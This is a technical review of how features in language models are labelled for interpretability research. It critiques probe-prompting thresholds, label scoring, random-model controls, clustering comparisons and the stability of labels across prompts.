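The errors are measured in standard deviations of the log-probability within a task. The gradient is clearly better, but the percentages make association look worse than it is. Guessing would get about half the signs right. The linear probe uses only the final token, so it predicts no change if the feature is inactive there, and Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as a wrong sign.

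Using linear probes on activity averaged over all the tokens removed nearly all of those zeros. The predicted sign still disagreed with the gradient's for 16% to 54% of the feature–task pairs, depending on the model and the kind of average, and the predicted effects were typically several times too large. The zeros at the final token therefore explain only part of the poor result.

Guo and colleagues give the example of the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", after which Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. They had used a statistical measure of importance to pick 39 features for questions about languages. Switching off the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 35.3%, while switching off the 23rd raised it to 40.3%. They chose this case by a rule that required a result in favour of gradients, so it doesn't show how often a lower-ranked feature has a larger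 effect than the top-ranked one.

A broader comparison covers 28 combinations of model and task. The researchers steered each feature by its maximum activation and measured its effect per unit of steering. The gradient had identified the feature with the largest effect in 16 combinations, and the importance measure had identified it in three, about as many as expected by chance.

### What gradients add, and where they fail

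A gradient supplies the information missing from the two-number example. In model B, the sensitivities are 1 for x and −3 for y, so the predicted effect of adding 1 to both is 1 − 3 = −2. This doesn't require a prompt on which y varies. One backward pass through the model, which takes about as much compute as a few ordinary runs, gives the sensitivities for every feature on a given prompt. The backward pass requires access to the model's weights and a choice of output to measure, such as the logit of "Austin".

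Guo and colleagues tested 380 pairs of feature and task with very small steering steps, and the gradient agreed in sign with the measured effect for all of them. That mainly confirms the calculation, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a tiny step. Larger steps are a better test. When the researchers took the features picked by the importance measure and steered them by their maximum activation, the gradient had the right sign for 95% to 98% of pairs, while the association had the right sign for 65% to 83%. At five times the maximum, the gradient was off by more than half its own size for 65% to 74% of pairs. Entity swaps at a strength of 20 may well be beyond the range where gradients are reliable, so researchers have to run the swaps to know their effects.

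Attribution graphs already contain similar estimates, since each edge's value is an activation multiplied by a fixed local weight. Birardi's pipeline uses these estimates to select features but not to name them. Checking whether each "Say (Austin)" feature has a positive total effect on the logit of "Austin" would be an easy way to catch wrong names.

Even a measured effect may not reveal how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues (2024), which can be illustrated with two values inside a model, x and y. Suppose x is 1 in texts about Texas and 0 in others, but does not affect the output. The output depends on y, which is always 0 in ordinary use. An experimenter takes the direction that combines x and y equally and copies the activity along it from a Texas text to another text. This changes (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the output changes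 because y has changed. The direction correlates with Texas, and editing along it changes the output, but activity along it does not affect the output in ordinary use.

### Scoring a label on unseen text

A label meant to describe what a feature will respond to should let a reader predict the feature's activations on texts the labeller hasn't seen. The reader is usually a language model, given one of three tests. In *detection*, the model predicts whether a text activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, it classifies whether the marked tokens in a text fit the label. In *simulation*, it estimates the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between its estimates and the true activations.

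Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured how well simple rules do on such tests without using the label. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In texts that activate the feature, Neuronpedia's software marks tokens with at least 30% of the highest activation. In the other texts, it marks as many tokens as have any activation in an average activating text, which is usually more. The averages are 1.9 marks in activating texts and 3.6 in the others, so a simple rule can separate the texts by counting marks.

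| Data | Rule that ignores the label | Score of the rule | Score of a language model with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, 500 features | Answer "no" if the number of marks matches the inactive texts | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Simulation on Neuronpedia's short passages, 49 features | Predict activity only on the middle token | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Simulation, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons published by OpenAI | Predict activity throughout the first five texts | 0.227 | 0.160 |

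The fuzzing scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on active and inactive texts, so guessing scores 0.5. The counting rule has an unfair advantage because Chen supplies it with the number of marks in the inactive texts. A version without this information still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the language models, but had no clear advantage on a small set of Gemma features. In the OpenAI data, the texts with the highest activations come first. GPT-4 didn't see that order, so this row shows only that the files contain a usable cue.

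Chen doesn't show that language models exploit these cues. After Chen gave both kinds of text the same distribution of marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but a Llama scorer's accuracy changed by only 0.001. Chen also found no clear evidence that the cues changed which features ranked highest, but that test was weak because it also failed to detect a cue that Chen had planted.

A score of 0.84 means little until one knows what score the same texts yield without the label. Chen recommends reporting each score alongside that of the best rule that does not use the label. Another good control is to give the scorer a different feature's label. On passages cut at random positions, the correlation for Jev, a commercial decision model, was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the right labels did contain information about the features.

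Chen also found that leaving out the marker that opens every text can distort measured probe responses. Recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.98 with Neuronpedia's when the marker was included, but only 0.08 when it was missing.

### Where scores and experts disagree

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with human judgement on 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B. Three language models wrote a label for each feature, and each label received scores for detection, fuzzing and similarity of meaning. Three interpretability researchers then sorted the features with a visual tool. They could judge a feature to be well explained, or blame the labels for missing a pattern in the wording or context. They could also blame the dictionary, because a feature responded to unrelated texts ("noisy activation") or because two features divided one concept arbitrarily.

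The experts classed 45% to 51% of the features as well explained and 43% to 46% as noisy. However, each expert gave a final category by hand to at most 106 features, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the hand labels and the classifier's labels with a reference set of 233 features that one of them had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The average F1 across the five categories was 0.60 to 0.65 for the hand labels and 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. Even allowing for the many difficult cases in the reference set, the estimate that about half the features are well explained is rough.

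A method that used only the scores recognised 10% of noisy features and classed 58% as well explained, while the experts, including their classifiers, recognised 67% to 87%. Noisy features shouldn't have simple names, so this is a serious weakness in filtering labels by score. The experts' average across categories was 0.37 to 0.41, little better than the 0.36 from the scores alone. Combining all three experts raised the average to 0.62, mostly because every feature in the reference set then had at least one manual label.

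Some faults don't show up when features are tested one at a time. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another responded to "state". Each had a reasonable label. Only a side-by-side comparison showed that the first feature seemed to respond to every "sta" word except "state". Similarly, a Texas feature might not respond to texts about Houston because a more specific feature responds instead. A feature's failure to respond to a probe therefore doesn't show that the model has failed to register the concept.

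One expert read the proposed labels before the example texts and later reversed three judgements, while the other two reversed none. One of those two wanted to type in a new sentence and see whether the feature responded, which a probe prompt allows.

### Random models and random dictionaries

A label can also score well and describe its feature accurately, yet reveal little about what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These models can't predict text, yet in many settings, especially in the larger models, labels for their features had fuzzing scores close to those for the trained models.

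This is probably because a random network still preserves information about which token it received. A dictionary can then find a feature for the word "Texas", and the label "the word 'Texas'" predicts that feature's activations very well. When Heap and colleagues removed this information by giving each occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, the scores fell to about chance.

They did find a difference in how widely the features respond. It uses the entropy of a feature's activation over different tokens:

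entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the total activation that falls on one token. A feature active only on "Texas" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on "Texas", "Houston", "Austin" and "Dallas" has an entropy of 2. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which fits the idea that the features become more abstract. In random models, it stayed low.

Some labels in the Dallas graph, such as "is" and "Dallas", might therefore look much the same if the model had learned nothing. Even a Say-X label could arise in a random model, because a feature in layer 20 could respond to both "is" and "the", and Birardi's rules could name it "Say (capital)". Training a dictionary on a randomised Gemma and running the pipeline on it would show how many labels come from the probes and rules alone.

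In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the dictionary instead. In some dictionaries, they fixed the encoder or the output directions at random values. In others, they let the output directions change during training but kept them close to their random starting points.

| Measure | Partly random dictionaries | Fully trained dictionaries |
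|---|---|---|
| Scores of automatic labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

"Random" is a little misleading here because, even with fixed output directions, the encoder can still learn when each feature should respond, and labels describe those responses. The adjustable directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. This allows a learned component of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of a direction's length, which is plenty in a space with thousands of dimensions. But the equal scores for targeted changes weaken the claim that a successful intervention proves the dictionary has found the model's own units.

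Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features of widely varying frequency. Three of four dictionary designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while explaining about 71% of the variance. So a dictionary can reconstruct activity fairly well and still lack a feature for a rare concept, and labelling its existing features well does not fix that.

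### Looking for texts that break the label

Most label scores compare activating texts with randomly chosen ones, so a label can score well even when it is too broad, such as "US states" for a feature that responds only to Texas. Neither Chen's matched marks nor a shuffled label would reveal this problem, so these tests also need hard negatives, such as texts about other states.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses counterexamples to revise the labels of features that seem to detect reasoning, much as SAGE and DAFI use them to revise labels. Experiments with inserted tokens first screen out many features that respond to particular words or short phrases. For each remaining feature, a language model examines the top tokens, some activating texts and the activation at each token. It proposes a description and then looks for counterexamples, for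 instance by paraphrasing an activating text so that the reasoning stays the same but the vocabulary, syntax or style changes. If the feature stops responding, "reasoning" was probably the wrong label, and the feature may track a habit of phrasing such as "let me check". The language model then writes a final description that includes the conditions under which the feature does and doesn't respond.

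Paraphrases could also test the labels in the Dallas graph. An experimenter could rewrite "The capital of Texas is" as "Texas is governed from", check that the model still predicts "Austin", and see which of the "Say (Austin)" features remain active. The experimenter should hold back some paraphrases and near misses to test the label's final wording.

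## How transparent and how stable the labelling is

A wrong label does less harm if other people can see where it came from and correct it. Birardi and Paulo presented probe prompting at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, as a "transparent rule-based pipeline", which is partly right. Anyone with the saved files can find the exact comparison that gave a feature its role, but will find it much harder to learn why the rule uses the number in that comparison, or why the probes cover some concepts and not others.

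### What an outsider can trace

| Stage | What an outsider can check | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the graph | The saved graph and the command that produced it | The settings for pruning it |
| Selecting features | Each feature's influence and the cut-off | The cut-off itself |
| Listing concepts | The final list | Why the language model or the user left a concept out |
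| Writing probes | The texts of the probes | Their wording, and which drafts to reject |
| Measuring activations | Every number, by running the model again | Almost nothing |
| Assigning roles | Which thresholds a feature met or missed | The thresholds and the layer limits |
| Naming | The peak token, the word lists and the search rule | The blacklist and the length of the search |
| Filtering | The groups before and after the filter | The 60% requirement, and which probes count towards it |

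Birardi and Paulo list the files they release for each subject area, including the graphs, probes, activations, and the groups from before and after the filter, so readers can see which features the filter removed. Running the pipeline on one prompt takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single graphics processor, so readers can check a label fairly quickly. Repeating the swap tests takes much more computation, since the US states alone took 17 hours on eight high-end processors.

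Once the probes exist, the pipeline always gives the same output for the same input. The paper describes the whole pipeline as fully deterministic, but in the November 2025 version a language model wrote the probes with some randomness, so someone who started again from the seed prompt would get different probes and perhaps different names. An outsider can reproduce a label by using the saved probes, and can test whether the label depends on those particular texts by generating several new sets and comparing the results.

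The thresholds are the hardest part to trace. In his forum post, Birardi describes looking at 70 peaks from 40 features on the early Dallas probes. About 43% of the peaks were on "is", 27% on formatting such as "entity:" at the start of a probe, and 20% on content words. He set the thresholds from this pattern, including the formatting peaks. The list of released files doesn't include his annotated printouts, so nobody else can check why the limit for peak consistency is 0.80 and not 0.60. The layer limits come from an expectation about where output features should be, which the pipeline never tests on individual features.

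Some of the checks in the post could hardly have failed. For example, Birardi reports that the names of the five most influential groups all match the word with the highest activation. But the pipeline chooses names by looking for that word, so this check could only reveal a programming error. He also takes the close match between the features' roles and their peak tokens as support for the thresholds, although the roles come from those peaks.

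The documentation is also inconsistent in places. Birardi gives the distance for finding a target word as five tokens in one part of the 2025 paper and seven in another. The published commands use the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, while other passages name the plain model. The 2025 instructions for reproducing the Dallas graph use the prompt "The capital of Texas is", which doesn't mention Dallas and so skips the step from city to state. The newer instructions have the right prompt. Anyone who follows the wrong version could get a different label without making a mistake.

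### Moving the thresholds by 10%

Birardi and Paulo tested about 8,000 features from all four subject areas by moving each of the four main thresholds up and down by 10%. Between 0.05% and 1.5% of the features (roughly 4 to 120) changed role, depending on the threshold. The paper's limitations section still lists threshold sensitivity as unmeasured, perhaps because it was written before this test.

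The result is less reassuring than it looks, because some of the measures can take only a few values. With five probes, peak consistency must be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Lowering its threshold from 0.80 to 0.72 can't change any labels, since no feature can have a value between the two. The threshold for functional confidence is 0.90, and moving it by 10% gives 0.81 or 0.99. Functional confidence is a fraction with a denominator of at most five, so its highest possible value below 1 is 0.8. All three thresholds therefore require a perfect score, and the test would show no change whatever the features were like. The test is more informative for sparsity, which can take any value in its range. The functional-versus-semantic figure can take any value in its range only if it compares activation strengths. If it is the percentage of probes with a functional peak, as in Birardi's post, it can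 take only a few values with five probes.

Choices other than the thresholds can matter much more. None of these 10% changes would affect feature 74108 in layer 20, whose published label is "Say (capital)". But its label depends on whether its weaker peak counts and whether "is" and "the" count as the same kind of peak.

The test also covers only roles, and names may be less stable. For one feature, the name "(capital) related" beat "(containing) related" by only 4%, so a single probe could have decided it. A better test would leave out one probe at a time, run the rules on the other four, and count how often the role or name changes. It would need only the existing activations.

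### Four roles or ten clusters

The rules sort features into four roles, apart from those left for review. To see whether the roles match natural groups in the data, Birardi and Paulo took six numbers from each feature's signature and applied three clustering methods. All three gave more than four groups:

| Method | How it works | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN | Finds dense regions and leaves out scattered points | 13 |
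| Ward clustering | Merges the most similar groups step by step | 8 |
| Gaussian mixture | Describes the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds | 10 |

For the Gaussian mixture, they chose the number of groups with the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L

Here p is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of features, and L measures how well the mixture fits the data. A lower BIC is better, so an extra group has to improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for its added parameters. Going from four groups to ten lowered the BIC by 113,000, or about 14 per feature.

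Meaningful kinds of feature probably explain only part of such a large improvement. If many features have exactly the same peak consistency, a mixture can fit them extremely well by placing a very narrow cloud on that value. The best number of groups may therefore partly reflect how few probes there are. Repeating the analysis with 20 probes per prompt would help separate the two explanations.

To compare the clusters with the roles, Birardi and Paulo use the *adjusted Rand index* (ARI). It counts the pairs of features that both groupings put together and corrects for chance:

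ARI = (shared pairs − expected shared pairs) / (average number of pairs − expected shared pairs)

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only as much as chance would predict. Suppose the rules put features A, B and C in one group and D, E and F in another, and a clustering method moves D into the first group. The rules place 6 pairs of features in the same group, the clustering places 7, and 4 of these pairs are common to both. With 15 possible pairs, we expect 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 common pairs by chance. The mean of 6 and 7 is 6.5, so the ARI is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) ≈ 0.32, although only one feature in six has moved.

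The ten-group mixture has an ARI of about 0.62 with the rules. When Birardi and Paulo used *k*-means to form exactly four groups, the ARI was 0.51 overall, with 0.60 for Products, 0.50 for Books, 0.35 for US states and 0.24 for Paintings. So the roles capture some structure in the signatures, but another method applied to the same data would give many features different roles, including in the Dallas graph's subject area. Better agreement wouldn't prove the roles correct, because both methods use the same signatures.

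Roles can be useful even if they don't match natural clusters, since a reader may still want to know which features seem to promote the answer. A more practical problem is that the single-token detector role seems to combine two kinds of feature, which form separate clumps in plots of the data. Birardi and Paulo suspect a fallback rule that gives this role to features that don't fit elsewhere. According to the post, feature 40780 in layer 0 got the role this way because it peaked on "is" but was too early for Say-X. If the pipeline saved the rule that produced each label, readers could separate the fallback features from those that met the standard conditions.

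### Whether features and names carry over

A label should also survive a change of wording. If the model used different features for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and "Dallas is in a state whose capital is", labels from one sentence would be of little use for the other. Birardi and Paulo describe a test of this with 97 entities and five differently worded prompts for each. They measure the overlap between two sets of features with the *Jaccard index*:

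J = features in both sets / features in at least one set

For example, in one comparison, 148 features appeared in both the Dallas and Oakland graphs, 55 only in the Dallas graph and 62 only in the Oakland graph. The index is 148 / 265 ≈ 0.56.

They also check whether a feature that appears in two graphs belongs to a supernode with the same name in each. The name may instead change to match the new entity, such as from "Texas" to "California", or change to something unrelated.

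| Domain | Jaccard index | Same name | Name changes with the entity | Unrelated name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 0.465 | 76.6% | 16.2% | 7.3% |
| Books | 0.308 | 47.5% | 12.8% | 39.7% |
| Products | 0.364 | 65.2% | 16.5% | 18.4% |
| Paintings | 0.286 | 71.0% | 9.9% | 19.1% |

The Jaccard figures seem to compare different entities, although the paper describes them as comparing different wordings for the same entity. The paper reports 1,225 pairs for US states, which is the number of possible pairs among 50 states. The other domains have 210, 91 and 66 pairs, the numbers of possible pairs among 21, 14 and 12 entities. Comparing five wordings for each state would give ten pairs per state, or 500 in total.

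This changes how we should read the results. An index of 0.465 would be disappointing for two questions about Texas, which should use mostly the same features. It would be reasonable for a question about Texas and one about California, since these should share features for grammar and capital cities but not for the names of places. For US states, the index falls from 0.54 in early layers to 0.29 in late ones, which would also make sense for different states because the late features have to promote different answers. But this reading leaves the rewording question open, as it was when Birardi listed paraphrases as untested in his post.

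The measured responses appear more stable than the names. Features shared between prompts peak on the same token in 85% to 98% of cases, depending on the domain, but keep the same name in only 47.5% to 76.6%. Birardi and Paulo think the high rate of unrelated names in the Books domain is partly due to trouble matching literary names such as "Anna Karenina".

In the paper, a name that changes with the entity counts as appropriate. The same allowance, applied in the post to 25 features shared by the Dallas and Oakland graphs, raises the agreement between their names from 68% to 96%. However, these changes suggest that the names are too specific. In the paper's larger comparison of the two graphs, 15 features are called "Say (Austin)" in one and "Say (Sacramento)" in the other. A feature has the same output directions in both graphs, so it can't directly promote only Austin on one prompt and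 only Sacramento on the other. These features more likely promote capital cities in general, and the pipeline takes the particular city from the probes.

Comparing graphs could therefore help to correct labels. If a feature is labelled "Say (Austin)" in one graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in another, the pipeline could rename it "Say (a state capital)". Similarly, "US state" would be a better name for a feature labelled "Texas" in one graph and "California" in the other. An experimenter could then test the broader label on a third state.

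A proper rewording test would also need baselines for comparison. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares circuits in language models that grade text. It measures overlap with the Jaccard index on the edges between components, so the values aren't directly comparable with those above, but the design would work here. On one task, the circuits before and after rewording the instructions overlapped by 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the data on the same task overlapped by 65% to 80%, circuits from related tasks by 24% to 49%, and random sets of edges by at most 5%. Rewording therefore changed the circuit about as much as using different examples did.

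The comparison between states could serve as a lower reference point for the Dallas graph. An index of 0.50 between two wordings about Texas would be far above chance but barely above the 0.465 for different states. The index also depends on what the sets contain. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports an index of about 0.9, but it compares attribution graphs at neighbouring layers for the same prompt, where high overlap is much easier to get.

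Experimenters can also use several wordings when selecting features. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) keeps a fact fixed, varies the phrasing over m prompts, and removes features that move in opposite directions on different prompts. It then combines a feature's scores Φ₁, …, Φₘ in a power mean:

combined score = ((Φ₁^ρ + … + Φₘ^ρ) / m)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = ½, the formula favours features that matter for every phrasing, and with ρ = 2 it favours features that matter a lot for one. Suppose one feature scores 2 on each of two prompts and another scores 4 and 0. Their combined scores are 2 and 1 with ρ = ½, but 2 and about 2.8 with ρ = 2, which reverses their order. For a label that should hold across wordings, ρ = ½ makes more sense.

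### The comparison with geometric clustering

In the November 2025 comparison on the Michael Jordan prompt, Birardi found more agreement on peak tokens in the rule-based groups (0.425) than in those based on activation similarity (0.183) or on layer and influence (0.301). The rules have a built-in advantage on this measure because they sort features by peak tokens.

The opposite happens with a measure closer to one of the other methods. The *silhouette score* shows whether features are closer to their own group than to the nearest other one:

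silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a feature's average distance to the rest of its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is 0.707 for the groups based on layer and influence and only 0.124 for those based on the rules. Birardi reasonably replies that features in neighbouring layers can have unrelated functions. The same objection applies to peak tokens, since a feature that detects "is" and one that promotes "Austin" can both peak on "is".

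The groups based on activation similarity have a silhouette score of −0.386, which means a typical feature is closer to another group than to its own. This is strange because Birardi says he chose this method's settings to maximise that score. He may have calculated the final score from different data. Either way, outperforming this grouping isn't strong evidence that the rules are good.

The comparison also covers only one graph and has no significance tests. Its size is unclear, because the paper gives 39 nodes and the post gives 172 features. The post may be counting a feature once for each probe, as it seems to do elsewhere. With five probes, it gives 7 features for the Dallas group "is" in one place and 35 in another.

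A fairer comparison would give every method the same probe responses, form the groups using some of the probes, and measure the agreement between peaks on the others. The groups should also be of similar sizes, because agreement is easier to reach in a small group and automatic in a group of one. If the rules still did better, that would be evidence that their groups carry over to new texts.

### Rerunning, explaining, editing and contesting labels

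Methods other than fixed rules can make labels auditable. The table compares fixed rules with a classifier trained on the signatures, which Birardi and Paulo propose as future work, and with the two automatic grouping methods from Patel and colleagues and Arora and colleagues.

| Method | Can others rerun it? | Can they explain one label? | Can they edit it? | Can they contest a label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
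| Fixed rules | Yes, from the saved probes | Yes, by following the thresholds | Easily, one rule at a time | Yes, with an activation or a rule |
| Learned classifier | Yes, from the saved weights | Depends on the type of classifier | By changing the training labels | Yes, especially if the training labels are public |
| Language model with published prompts | Yes, but the result may vary | Only partly | Easily, but the effects are hard to predict | Yes, with a feature description or passage |
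| Gradient clustering | Yes, from the code and fixed settings | Partly, from the similarities | By changing the similarity measure or number of groups | Yes, with a feature's effect on the output |

Birardi (2025) rejects learned methods because they lack explicit criteria. That is a good argument against a large neural network, but a small decision tree consists of explicit thresholds, as the current rules do. If several people labelled a few hundred features and published their labels, a tree trained on them might be easier to audit than the current rules. Readers could trace each threshold back to examples and see where the annotators disagreed. The tree would reproduce any mistakes the annotators shared, so it would still need testing on features the annotators hadn't seen.

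Patel and colleagues publish every instruction they give to the language model, including a limit of five words for a group's name and a rule against groups for grammatical words. Readers can therefore find conflicts, such as an instruction to leave weak features ungrouped and another to put borderline features in a plausible group. If the model includes a doubtful feature in a group, we can't tell which instruction led to that. The model also outputs reasons for its groups, but these are more text from the same model and may not reflect how it formed the groups.

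Exact reruns are also harder with a commercial language model, because its provider can change or withdraw it. Saving all the answers preserves the original groups but doesn't show how much they would vary between runs. Patel and colleagues repeat the scoring questions with five random seeds, which makes the scores more stable. Repeating the grouping itself five times would show which features are grouped together every time.

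Gradient clustering gives more information about what a feature does. Arora and colleagues calculate which input tokens activate each neuron and which outputs it promotes, so a reader can see why two neurons count as similar. But their algorithm forms groups using all the similarities at once, so no single threshold determines a neuron's group, and adding or removing a few neurons can change which groups others are assigned to.

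Some choices in that method also depend on what the researchers value. Arora and colleagues chose a version with a silhouette score of 0.19 at 64 groups over another that scores 0.27. They did so because its groups are more even in size and almost never combine neurons with entirely opposite effects. In the other version, 5.2% of pairs within a group have entirely opposite effects. The choice is sensible, and readers with other priorities can use the published scores to choose differently.

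Fixed rules are the easiest of the four to edit. The online demo of probe prompting has sliders for the thresholds, so users can adapt the rules to a new model, but they can also keep moving the sliders until a feature gets the name they expected. Anyone who publishes labels from adjusted rules should therefore report the original settings, the changes and how many features got a different label as a result.

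### A record for disputing a label

Another person needs the data and settings behind a label to reproduce it. Disputing the label also requires knowing which other labels came close and what evidence would count against it. The table gives this information for feature 74108, using the numbers that Birardi and Paulo publish and treating the feature as inactive on the other three probes.

| Item | Entry for feature 74108 in layer 20 |
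|---|---|
| Label | Say (capital) |
| Model and dictionary | Gemma-2-2B and its published CLT; state whether the model is the plain or instruction-tuned version |
| Seed prompt | The capital of the state containing Dallas is |
| Selection | Features that account for 95% of total influence |
| Probes | All five texts, the instructions to the language model that wrote them, and any rejected drafts |
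| Activations | Probe 2: 26.3 on "is". Probe 4: 17.0, 20.9, 29.9 and 62.9 on functional words, with the highest just before "capital" |
| Counting choices | The weaker peak counts; "is" and "the" count as the same type |
| Rules | Fails the single-token rule with two distinct peaks; passes Say-X with a difference of 100, a functional confidence of 1 and layer 20 |
| Choice of name | The next content word after the strongest peak |
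| Stability filter | Passes if only active probes count (2 of 2); fails if all probes count (2 of 5) |
| Other possible labels | "the" if probe 2 doesn't count; review if functional words count separately; "Say (Austin)" if the name comes from probe 2 |
| Evidence against the label | The response of 26.3 in probe 2, where the next word should be "Austin" |
| Missing evidence | Responses to near misses, and the effect of this feature alone on the logit of "capital" |
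| Changes | Who changed the label or settings, when and why |

The counting choices and the filter entry are inferences from the published label, because the paper doesn't state them clearly. The pipeline should save both automatically, along with the exact text behind each activation. The 2025 paper gives the feature's highest activation as 63.31, and the newer table gives 62.9. The older value may come from the early probes, which began with words such as "attribute:", but nobody can confirm this without the texts.

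Someone who doubts the label could first test it with two new texts. If the feature promotes the word "capital", it should respond at the end of "London is the United Kingdom's", provided that the model expects "capital" next. It should barely respond at the end of "The capital of France is", where the next word should be "Paris". If it responds strongly to both, "capital cities" would be a better label, even though the feature still meets every condition for "Say (capital)". The person could then add both texts, their activations and the new label to the record.
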